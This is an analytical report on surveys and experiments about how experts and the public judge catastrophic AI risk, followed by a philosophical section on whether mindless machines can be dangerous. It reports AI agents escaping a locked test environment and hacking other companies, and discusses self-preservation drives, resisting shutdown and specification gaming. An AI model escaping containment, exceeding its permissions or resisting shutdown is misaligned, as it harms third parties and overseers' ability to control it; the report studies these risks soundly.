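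The clearest division was between safety researchers and everyone else. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
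| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups differed least over whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, and far more over whether people could then switch it off and how soon any of this might matter. Academics and industry researchers were close to neutral on most statements.

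### What a correlation of −0.23 means

Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Familiarity with the idea accounts statistically for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. If all 111 people answered both questions, the true correlation among experts like these could plausibly be anywhere from −0.40 to −0.05. However, Field's percentages for people's careers fit 86 answers better than 111. If only 86 people answered both questions, the range would extend to −0.02, which is almost no link.

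He describes the link as strong in his conclusion, which is hard to justify. Comparing four safety ideas with five key beliefs also gives 20 possible correlations, and about one of those would look significant by chance even if none were real.

Experts who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well were less likely to agree that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI (15%, compared with 41% of the rest). But only 23% of the sample knew the idea that well, or about 26 people if everyone answered, so the 15% is about four people.

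These figures also count against Yampolskiy's claim that an intelligent person could hardly study the best of this literature and stay unconvinced. Among the experts who said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% still thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. That difference could easily be chance in such a small group. People may also overstate what they know, so some of the 29% may never have studied the argument properly.

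### A few worried specialists

Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, teaching sceptics the arguments should make them more worried. But people may also learn the arguments because they are already worried. A student who hears a frightening podcast about AI may apply for a safety fellowship and learn there what instrumental convergence is. She would then appear in a survey as a worried expert who knows the arguments, even though learning them didn't cause her worry.

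This kind of selection effect is likely among safety researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside the universities. Terms such as "coherent extrapolated volition" are much more common there than in ordinary computer science departments, so knowing them may reflect who someone mixes with as well as what they have learned.

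The survey had very few safety researchers, most of them from the ERA fellowship. If the career percentages come from 86 answers, there were eight. Seven of them probably rated the statements, because their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh. None of the seven can have agreed that we can always turn AI off, because their average for that statement was 1.29, and one person agreeing would have made it higher.

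Such a small group can still have a large effect on the results. If all seven knew scalable oversight well, removing them would leave about 19 people who did, of whom about four (21%) thought we could always turn AI off. The gap with the other experts would shrink from 26 points to 20, and with so few people, that gap could be due to chance.

The correlation of −0.23 may depend even more on the safety researchers. The published percentages imply that they rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence at roughly 3.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, while everyone else averaged roughly 1.1. If those averages are right, the correlation among everyone else would be weaker than −0.1. Field could check this by leaving the safety researchers out of his raw data.

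The low response rate could instead have hidden part of a real link between knowledge and worry. If some people replied because they knew the subject and others because they were worried about it, the sample would include too few people who were neither knowledgeable nor worried. That would make the link look weaker than it is.

The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with machine learning itself. Field thinks this is because they care more about future systems than about how present ones fail. The presence of safety researchers among the experts may also explain this result, since they knew less than the others about difficult technical ideas such as Markov random fields.

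### Five minutes of reading

The survey included a small experiment that avoids a selection problem: people who choose to read about safety may differ from those who don't. Each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rated the same statements again.

- Stuart Russell's passage summarised the fear that AI will not share human goals.
- Bill Joy's was an older warning, mainly about other technologies.
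- Leopold Aschenbrenner's told a vivid story about AI in the near future.
- The fourth was a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI. It did not mention AGI or extinction, so it served as a comparison.

After reading, people were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance. The four passages had similar effects, although readers found Russell's the most convincing. Field takes the small change as a sign that experts have robust worldviews and find it hard to update them.

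The experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference. Only 87 people got past the reading task, about 22 for each passage. With groups that size, one passage could have moved people half a point more than another on the five-point scale without producing a clear result. The reading also took less than five minutes, and a researcher who has thought about AI for ten years may need more than that to change her mind, whichever side is right.

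The result still suggests that unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't fully explain scepticism. Some participants read an argument, understood it and rejected it. One wrote that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and that the same reasoning applied to computer chips would lead to impossibly small transistors. Another dismissed what they had read as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". In answer to a separate question about misconceptions, one expert said the real danger was slow damage to society, such as fake news and growing inequality, rather than rogue AI.

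### An hour of conversation

Field built his list of statements from earlier interviews by Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University. He had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, pick out the main objections in 42 of the transcripts. Gates's *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* examines whether the researchers' backgrounds predicted how they reacted.

Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each, and presented two arguments to them. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. In each case, 55 of the 97 accepted the argument at some point in the conversation.

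Gates found that researchers who had already heard of AI safety or AI alignment were "weakly but fairly robustly" more likely to be sympathetic. Of the nearly 60 who had never heard of AI alignment, 30 (a little over half) accepted the first argument once Gates had explained it, compared with a little under two-thirds of those who had heard of alignment.

Gates also drew on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which breaks down answers to the 2022 AI Impacts survey. Early-career researchers seemed more concerned about the risks than senior ones, and industry researchers more concerned than academics. But in Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, so where someone works doesn't seem to reliably predict how worried they are.

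The sympathetic researchers were also no less accomplished than the rest. Those who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index, a measure of how much other scientists cite a person's work. People at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic, with a correlation of 0.37 among the 67 researchers with a university ranking. Gates looked at dozens of relationships without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of them will be flukes. But the interviews don't support the idea that only weak or marginal researchers take the danger seriously.

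According to Gates, thinking that AGI will happen at all was also "approximately a prerequisite" for concern about the risks. A researcher who doesn't expect anyone to build a superhuman machine can understand the whole argument about switching one off and still not worry.

The interviews seem to have had more effect than Field's passages. Of 58 people asked whether they had changed their mind about anything, 24 said yes. Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 who answered an email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it led them to do something new at work.

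These figures are hard to interpret. Gates tended not to ask people whether they had changed their minds if they seemed unlikely to have done so, which inflates the share who said yes. The question about lasting effects didn't cover whether people had become more or less worried. There was also no comparison group of people who talked to Gates about something else.

The sample was also biased. Gates says that few people responded to the invitations and that those who did tended to be friendly, which may have made them more willing to tell an interviewer that an argument sounds reasonable. The invitations didn't mention AI safety, which should have reduced the number of people who agreed because they were already interested in it.

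### Knowing an argument and accepting it

Several people who follow this debate doubt that a lack of knowledge is the main problem. A comment on an effective altruism forum, *Do you plan on doing any research into the cruxes of disagreement*, objects to research that assumes the safety arguments are correct and looks only for the best way to present them. The commenter had only glanced through what some machine learning researchers wrote, but had the impression that many of them knew the basic ideas and "seemed to not buy it". The objection is fair, because researchers who treat disagreement as ignorance from the start won't find out whether the sceptics have good reasons.

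*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an essay by someone who thinks the danger is real, argues that most machine learning researchers assume things will go well by default and see no need to change anything until the evidence to the contrary is overwhelming. According to the essay, most have no firm belief that AGI is far off or bound to go well. Two researchers could therefore know the same arguments and still disagree about whether advanced AI must be proven safe before it's built or proven dangerous before work on it stops.

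### Hinton and Bengio

The best-known experts to have changed their minds are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Both had understood neural networks for decades before they started warning the public about them. In 2024 they co-wrote an article in the journal *Science* on managing extreme risks from AI.

Progress in AI seems to have influenced Hinton and Bengio more than any new argument. Hinton said in 2023, after leaving Google, that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. Bengio also shortened his estimate after ChatGPT appeared. Expecting such machines sooner made the rest of the safety argument more urgent. Selman described a similar change among AI researchers a decade earlier, when machine perception began to work.

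Their cases show that experts with deep technical knowledge can still be afraid of AI, and can become so late in their careers, but not how often this happens. LeCun saw the same progress and was not persuaded. Experts who read the safety literature and stay calm are also unlikely to make the news.

### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people who work at companies building the most advanced AI models published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter had more than 1,200 signatures a day later, and Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 on 2 August.

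Many of these people must know AI as well as anyone outside their companies, and surveys of published researchers probably miss a lot of them. But the letter is a poor guide to what insiders as a whole believe. We don't know how many people had the chance to sign, so the signatories could be a large share of the technical staff or a small one. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy, or disliked some of the wording.

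Signing the letter is also weak evidence that someone fears extinction. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes the letter as asking the US government to back an international project to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the tools are for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely could still want such tools as a precaution.

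Signing probably took little courage for some employees. OpenAI publicly supported the letter's aim in a statement quoted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Employees whose company and senior colleagues back a letter may sign it partly to fit in.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the signatures to the safety arguments, because some of the people who signed may have been reacting to a recent incident instead. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had long favoured rapid progress, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

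## Does giving people information change how worried they are?

Alarming headlines make people slightly more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and one talk about extinction had a much larger effect on some newcomers to the topic. But experts and forecasters who argued about the danger for months hardly changed each other's minds.

Unlike surveys, experiments can show how information affects people, because researchers randomly choose who gets it. Large groups chosen this way will be very similar at the start in age, schooling, temperament and everything else, even traits nobody measured. Any sizeable difference in their answers afterwards almost certainly comes from the information.

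Questioning the same people before and after a lesson is a weaker test without a comparison group. They may change their answers because of something in the news, or because they can tell what the teacher hopes to hear.

The kind of information matters too. A lesson on how AI works might explain why chatbots make things up. An argument about AI's dangers gives reasons for expecting harm, which people can examine and reject. People mostly learn from a headline that somebody is alarmed. An experiment with headlines is therefore weak evidence about how a course would affect people's worry.

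### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people. The participants in the first and third were American, and half of those in the second were British. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their predictions before collecting the data.

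Three groups each read five headlines with a few opening lines. The first group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. The last column gives the results corrected for the dozens of predictions the researchers tested.

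| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI could cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Immediate harm is likely within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
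| Immediate harm would have a big impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people slightly more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 on the five-point scale is 7% of the scale's range, and the rise of 0.31 on the ten-point scale is about 3%.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the "distraction hypothesis", the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. They found no consistent sign of this. The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment fits the hypothesis, but it disappeared when they repeated the question with a larger sample. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction became more likely to think that AI could also cause immediate harm.

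That is good evidence about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts this evidence but leaves open whether talk of extinction distracts institutions. A government has limited money and staff for AI safety, so it may have to neglect one danger to work on another, even if voters worry about both.

All four groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes people as "much more worried" about present risks. But the ratings above measure beliefs about AI, not fear of it. People also rated the impact of existential harm about the same as the impact of immediate harm, which is strange if existential harm means everyone dies. They may have found extinction hard to imagine,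 or a ten-point scale may be too short to separate it from other very bad outcomes.

Hoes and Gilardi report no later survey of the same people, so the effect may have faded by the next morning.

### News about what AI can do

Learning about AI's abilities, rather than its dangers, may also affect how people feel about it. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025), 1,491 Americans from a nationally representative panel read three short news extracts, one each on language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI, including GPT-4, the use of software to detect cervical cancer in images, and the companion chatbot Replika. The other half read about non-AI scientific advances in the same three areas.

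People trusted the AI advances less than the others. The difference was smallest in medicine and largest in dating. When the researchers looked for feelings and beliefs that might explain it, fear mattered most for language, excitement for medicine and perceived benefit to society for dating. So people who distrusted a cancer detector seem to have done so more from a lack of excitement than from fear.

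This experiment can't show whether reading about AI makes people more afraid of it, because the comparison group read about other scientific advances instead of reading nothing. People may have already distrusted AI and applied that distrust to what they read. The extracts described what AI can do but said little about how it works, so the experiment doesn't test Hilliard and colleagues' claim that teaching people about AI's capabilities and limits would calm them. To test it, a researcher would have to give the lessons to a random half of a group and measure everyone's fear afterwards, preferably again some months later.

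### Messages meant to make people act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested warnings about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. A parent can picture a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues also note that few people searched for "AI regulation" even after famous researchers signed warnings about extinction. Searches rose only when news reports in August 2025 linked chatbots to suicides.

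The first reason doesn't fit the headline experiments well. Headlines about extinction made people slightly more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. If people protected themselves by dismissing messages about death, their beliefs should have stayed the same or become more sceptical. The third reason fits better, because someone can accept that a danger exists and still not write to a politician about it.

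*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, seems to contradict this theory because it did influence the public. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima or lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, messages about extinction could start to work after a serious AI accident.

The researchers work for organisations that want stronger AI policies, and they wanted to learn how to win support for those policies. Their test is therefore a guide to which messages might bring people into a campaign, but it doesn't measure which ones frighten people most.

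### An hour about extinction

A full argument may change how worried people are more than a headline does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey at Harvard University of people who heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

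Of the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%. How much people changed their estimates depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
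|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All these groups had given similar estimates at the start, so the newcomers' estimates did not simply have more room to rise. More likely, people who had already read the arguments had little left to learn from the talk. The fall among the self-described experts comes from only two people, so it could easily be chance.

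The newcomers also became more confident in their own estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. They can't have learned very much in an hour, so their confidence may have grown faster than their knowledge, an effect Drummond and Fischhoff suggest education sometimes has.

The survey had no comparison group, and Soares and Kestin, who ran the event, also wrote up the results. People who have just listened to an alarming speaker may feel they ought to give a higher number, although the answers were anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they stayed unconvinced, the average change among everyone who came would be smaller.

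It is also unclear how long the change lasted, because nobody questioned the audience again months later, as Gates did with AI researchers.

### Four months of argument

The extinction risk estimates from superforecasters and experts that Hilliard and colleagues cite come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 to test whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade each other. According to *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the 169 participants exchanged millions of words, but their estimates barely moved closer together, and they disagreed most about AI.

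This happened even though the forecasters had an incentive to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if people weigh evidence purely rationally, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. In support, the researchers point out that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Both observations are about the worried side, but sceptics may look for confirmation just as eagerly.

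Events since then have not shown which group should have moved toward the other's view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. For example, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. But across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought extinction was.

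The blogger Scott Alexander offered a simpler explanation for the lack of agreement. He suggested that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI before, and that discussing them for a couple of months alongside a dozen other questions was not enough.

### Eighty hours with the other side

The institute tested this idea in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The sceptics read recommended essays on the danger and questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views.

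| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate, before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate, after | 0.46% | 23.8% |

As a group, the sceptics barely changed their estimates. Five raised theirs and four lowered them, not counting one who had mistyped the first estimate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because, after the recent release of GPT-4, they were relieved that governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. These three might have lowered their estimates even without talking to the sceptics.

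Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, since each side could summarise most of the other's arguments. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics had left out one of the worried group's main points, that human survival would itself require many things to go right.

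Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would exceed humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of AI doing severe harm to humanity at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%.

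The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The worried participants thought about how often the arrival of humans had wiped out large animals. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and put little weight on long theoretical arguments, so a reading list full of such arguments was unlikely to persuade them. They said they would take more notice of a demonstration, such as independent testers finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Whether testers would find this was one of the best questions the participants could come up with, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average close only about 1.2 of the roughly 23 percentage points between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant.

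The sceptics' low starting point made a large change even harder. Their estimate of 0.10% means odds of 1 to 999, and the worried group's final estimate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Under the standard rule for updating probabilities, a sceptic moving from 0.10% to 20% would need evidence about 250 times as likely to appear if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't, and an essay rarely provides evidence that strong.

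The institute had also picked sceptics who were likely to be stubborn. They had all taken part in the 2022 tournament and still thought the risk was under 1%, so the arguments had already failed to persuade them. People without a settled opinion may respond more. But scientists in other fields also find it hard to change their minds in this kind of project. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* collects the experiences of scholars who have worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

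### Thinking of AI without being prompted

Outside these experiments, more Americans have started to connect AI with human extinction. In a question that doesn't mention AI, the Existential Risk Observatory asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who listed AI, robots or computers rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

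With 300 people per survey, the rise from 12% to 15% could be due to chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% could not. Otto, who reported the results for the organisation, still calls the method rough. Some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves, so he doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful on its own. He is more confident about the upward trend.

Readers of the Existential Risk Observatory post also objected that someone may know all about the danger from AI and still rank nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid above it. Another person may rank AI first but think extinction almost impossible. Otto replied that few people have three other serious extinction worries, and that asking for probabilities usually produced similar trends. His first point doesn't address the person who ranks AI first, who counts as aware but may not be worried at all.

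These surveys can't show what caused the rise. People may have heard the arguments for extinction risk, seen a film or been impressed by a chatbot. The share of Americans who named AI as an extinction risk has doubled since 2023, but in Pew's surveys the share who were mainly concerned about AI was the same in 2026 as in 2023. Many people may have come to see AI as an extinction risk without becoming more worried about it overall.

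### Content and amount

What people read seems to matter more than how much they read. In the headline experiments, reading about existential risk raised belief in existential harm more than belief in immediate harm (0.28 compared with 0.18 in the first experiment, and 0.25 compared with 0.12 in the third). In the Clearer Thinking survey, participants who read longer descriptions of AI's dangers were not clearly more concerned than those who read one sentence on each danger. Spending 80 hours on the subject had almost no effect on the sceptical forecasters.

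This conclusion is tentative because none of these researchers varied both the content and the amount of information for the same kind of audience. The content also made no clear difference in Field's small reading experiment with AI experts.

The audience may matter as much as the content. At Harvard, everyone attended the same one-hour session, which raised the estimates of 60% of those who knew a little about the subject and none of the self-described experts. A campaigner or teacher who tests a message on newcomers could therefore greatly overestimate its effect on people who have heard it before.

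## If machines cannot truly think, is AI safe?

AI could be dangerous even if no machine ever truly thinks. Lacking a mind would make a machine safe only if that lack also limited what the machine could do, and mind-body dualism doesn't by itself imply such a limit.

However, dualism could make most warnings about AI seem irrelevant. Someone who believes that thought needs a soul has no reason to care whether superintelligence is predicted for 2045 or 2450, because on that view it will never arrive. The reasoning has four steps.

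1. Thinking requires a non-physical mind or soul.
2. Machines have no such mind.
3. So machines cannot truly think.
4. So machines cannot threaten humanity.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps, but step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because things that can't think can still be dangerous. The smallpox virus killed hundreds of millions of people. People fear AI for a different reason, which is that it might outwit them. A defender of the argument could say that outwitting someone takes thought, but chess programs outwit their opponents, whether or not anyone calls that thinking. To complete the argument, the defender has to show that a machine without a soul could never behave as though it had one.

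### Descartes's two tests

The French philosopher René Descartes believed he could show that machines cannot truly think. In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he imagined machines built to look and act like people, and described two ways to tell them from real people.

Descartes's first test was language. He accepted that a machine might utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it. But he said it could never arrange words to give a sensible answer to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. His second test was general action. A machine might do some things better than any person, but it would fail at others because each of its parts would suit only one kind of task. People, by contrast, could use reason, a "universal instrument", in any situation. Descartes thought nobody could fit enough parts into one machine to deal with everything that happens in life.

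His dualism is therefore testable. It predicts that machines will never be capable of certain behaviour. If a machine did behave that way, either the behaviour doesn't require a soul or the machine has one.

Descartes's claim about parts was wrong. Alan Turing explained in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that a digital computer doesn't need new machinery for each task. With enough memory and time, one computer can do the work of any other if someone gives it the right program. Machine learning has since weakened the claim further, because engineers no longer have to foresee every situation and write a rule for it.

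Chatbots now give sensible answers on almost any subject, so Descartes's prediction about language looks false. His prediction about action is harder to settle because "everything that happens in life" includes endless tasks, so his followers can always look for one that machines still can't do. But a machine that can't do everything could still be dangerous, for example if it could design a deadly virus.

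### The theological objection

In his paper, Turing also proposed a language test, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He then answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. The first was that God has given an immortal soul to every man and woman but to no animal or machine, so neither can think.

Turing said he couldn't accept any part of this, but tried to answer it in religious terms. He thought the argument limited God, who is supposed to be all-powerful. If God wished, he could give a soul to an elephant, perhaps once a mutation had given it a good enough brain. God could give one to a machine too. The engineers who built it would be no more guilty of usurping God's power to create souls than parents are when they have children.

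This reply challenges step 2. It implies that believers can't be sure machines will never have souls, but it offers no reason to think God would ever give a machine one. Most people who have written about the objection still consider it very weak, but Bringsjord (2010) argues in *God, souls, and Turing* that it is stronger than they think.

Selmer Bringsjord runs an AI laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. Yampolskiy also cites other papers by Bringsjord as examples of the view that superintelligence is impossible or extremely unlikely. A person can evidently know a great deal about AI, take the soul seriously and doubt that superintelligence will ever exist, but one example doesn't show how common that combination is.

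Unlike Descartes's argument, the theological objection doesn't predict what machines will do. A believer could talk to a brilliant machine for years and still say that it wasn't really thinking because it had no soul. The objection therefore gives no reason to think the machine is safe.

### Three meanings of "machines cannot think"

People who say that machines can't truly think may be making any of three claims.

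- **Machines cannot be conscious.** There is nothing it feels like to be one, however clever it seems.
- **Machines cannot match human performance.** They will always be worse than people at some important kinds of mental work.
- **Machines cannot pursue goals of their own.** They do what people program them to do and nothing else.

Whether a machine is conscious has no direct bearing on how dangerous it is. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controlled a robotic knight that could crush them would want to know how well it played, not whether it enjoyed winning. MIRI adds that discovering a machine was conscious would mainly affect what people owed it. MIRI exists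 to warn people about advanced AI, but its point here doesn't depend on how likely a disaster is.

The claim about performance matters for safety, but only if it covers dangerous skills. If machines could never match people at planning, science or persuasion, it would be much harder for them to take control from humans. However, a machine that could never write a great poem might still be excellent at breaking into computers.

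The claim about goals also matters, but "goal" has two senses. In the full sense, a goal is something a person wants. In a weaker sense, a system has a goal if it consistently chooses actions that lead to a certain result, as the chess computer Deep Blue did with checkmate. Perhaps no machine can have goals in the full sense, but one that pursues a harmful result in the weaker sense could kill just as many people as a machine that wanted that result.

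### Searle on machines without motives

The American philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that a lack of consciousness makes AI safe. In a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books, he argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives, and that people merely design them to behave as if they did. He said the fear that a malicious superintelligence will destroy us makes sense only if the malice is real, which would require consciousness.

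This is a good answer to anyone who expects robots to hate people, as they do in films. But Searle also conceded that behaviour is all that matters when a computer flies an aircraft or plays chess, and that a person could program robots to kill every human they saw. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, summarises Searle's view as being that computers are dangerous only when people misuse them, as they can misuse fires and nuclear reactors. But a reactor, which has no desires, can also melt down when nobody is misusing it.

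Searle's critics replied that malice was never the main worry. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) says Searle has the matter backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. For example, a machine designed to win people's approval might do so most easily by changing people so that they approve of whatever it does. Hibbard also expects people to be careless about such dangers when they use powerful machines to compete with each other.

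In a reply that MIRI quotes, Stuart Russell explains how a machine could do great harm without wanting to. Suppose the outcome of its decisions depends on several quantities, but its instructions mention only some of them. If the machine is good at its job, it will often push the others to extremes whenever this brings even a tiny gain in the ones it is scored on.

For instance, a company might use AI to plan deliveries and score it on parcels delivered and fuel used. The drivers' rest affects the results but isn't part of the score. If cutting rest gets one more parcel delivered, the system will keep cutting it until the drivers have none. It does this without ill will, by following the company's instructions.

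Software without motives has already caused harm on a small scale. MIRI describes how faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost the firm $440 million. A person eventually stopped it, so the example doesn't show that people could lose control permanently.

Bostrom had anticipated Searle's objection. In his book, he leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. In a footnote, he disagrees with Searle about whether a machine could have real thoughts about the world, but says the question seems irrelevant to the book's concerns. MIRI points out that Searle's review mentions neither passage.

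### Could thinking well require consciousness?

The dualist argument could still work if people need consciousness to plan or to understand each other. The claim that machines can't be conscious would then imply that they can't match human performance. MIRI admits that it can't rule this out, because nobody knows what consciousness does for people or why it evolved.

Like Descartes's argument, the repaired argument predicts that machines will fail at certain tasks. Each time a machine that seems to have no experiences succeeds at one of them, the prediction becomes less plausible. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in July 2026 had to plan their attacks, and they went beyond what their developers allowed by escaping from a locked test.

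A dualist's best reply is that these systems get their apparent intelligence from people, who do have minds, by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. When a loudspeaker plays a piano sonata, nobody credits it with the pianist's skill. On this view, the agents that hacked the companies had learned human methods and followed a task further than anyone intended, without wanting anything.

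All of that may be true, and it would support step 3, that machines can't truly think. But it doesn't support step 4, because the companies were still hacked, and knowing that the hackers' skill was borrowed would not have helped them.

A dualist could instead point to whatever machines still do badly and say that those tasks require a soul. This is a respectable prediction, but it can't reassure anyone for long unless the dualist names a skill in advance, explains why it requires a soul, and shows that AI without that skill would be harmless.

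### Doubts about wanting

People can also argue that machines have no goals without mentioning consciousness or the soul. The psychologist Steven Pinker, as MIRI quotes him, says that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He thinks people who fear AI are projecting the psychology of dominant males onto intelligence. Evolution gave humans a desire for power, and engineers have no reason to build it into machines.

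Bostrom agrees that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including one as pointless as calculating the digits of pi. But he argues that, because of instrumental convergence, such a machine would have a reason to acquire more computers even if engineers hadn't built in a desire for power.

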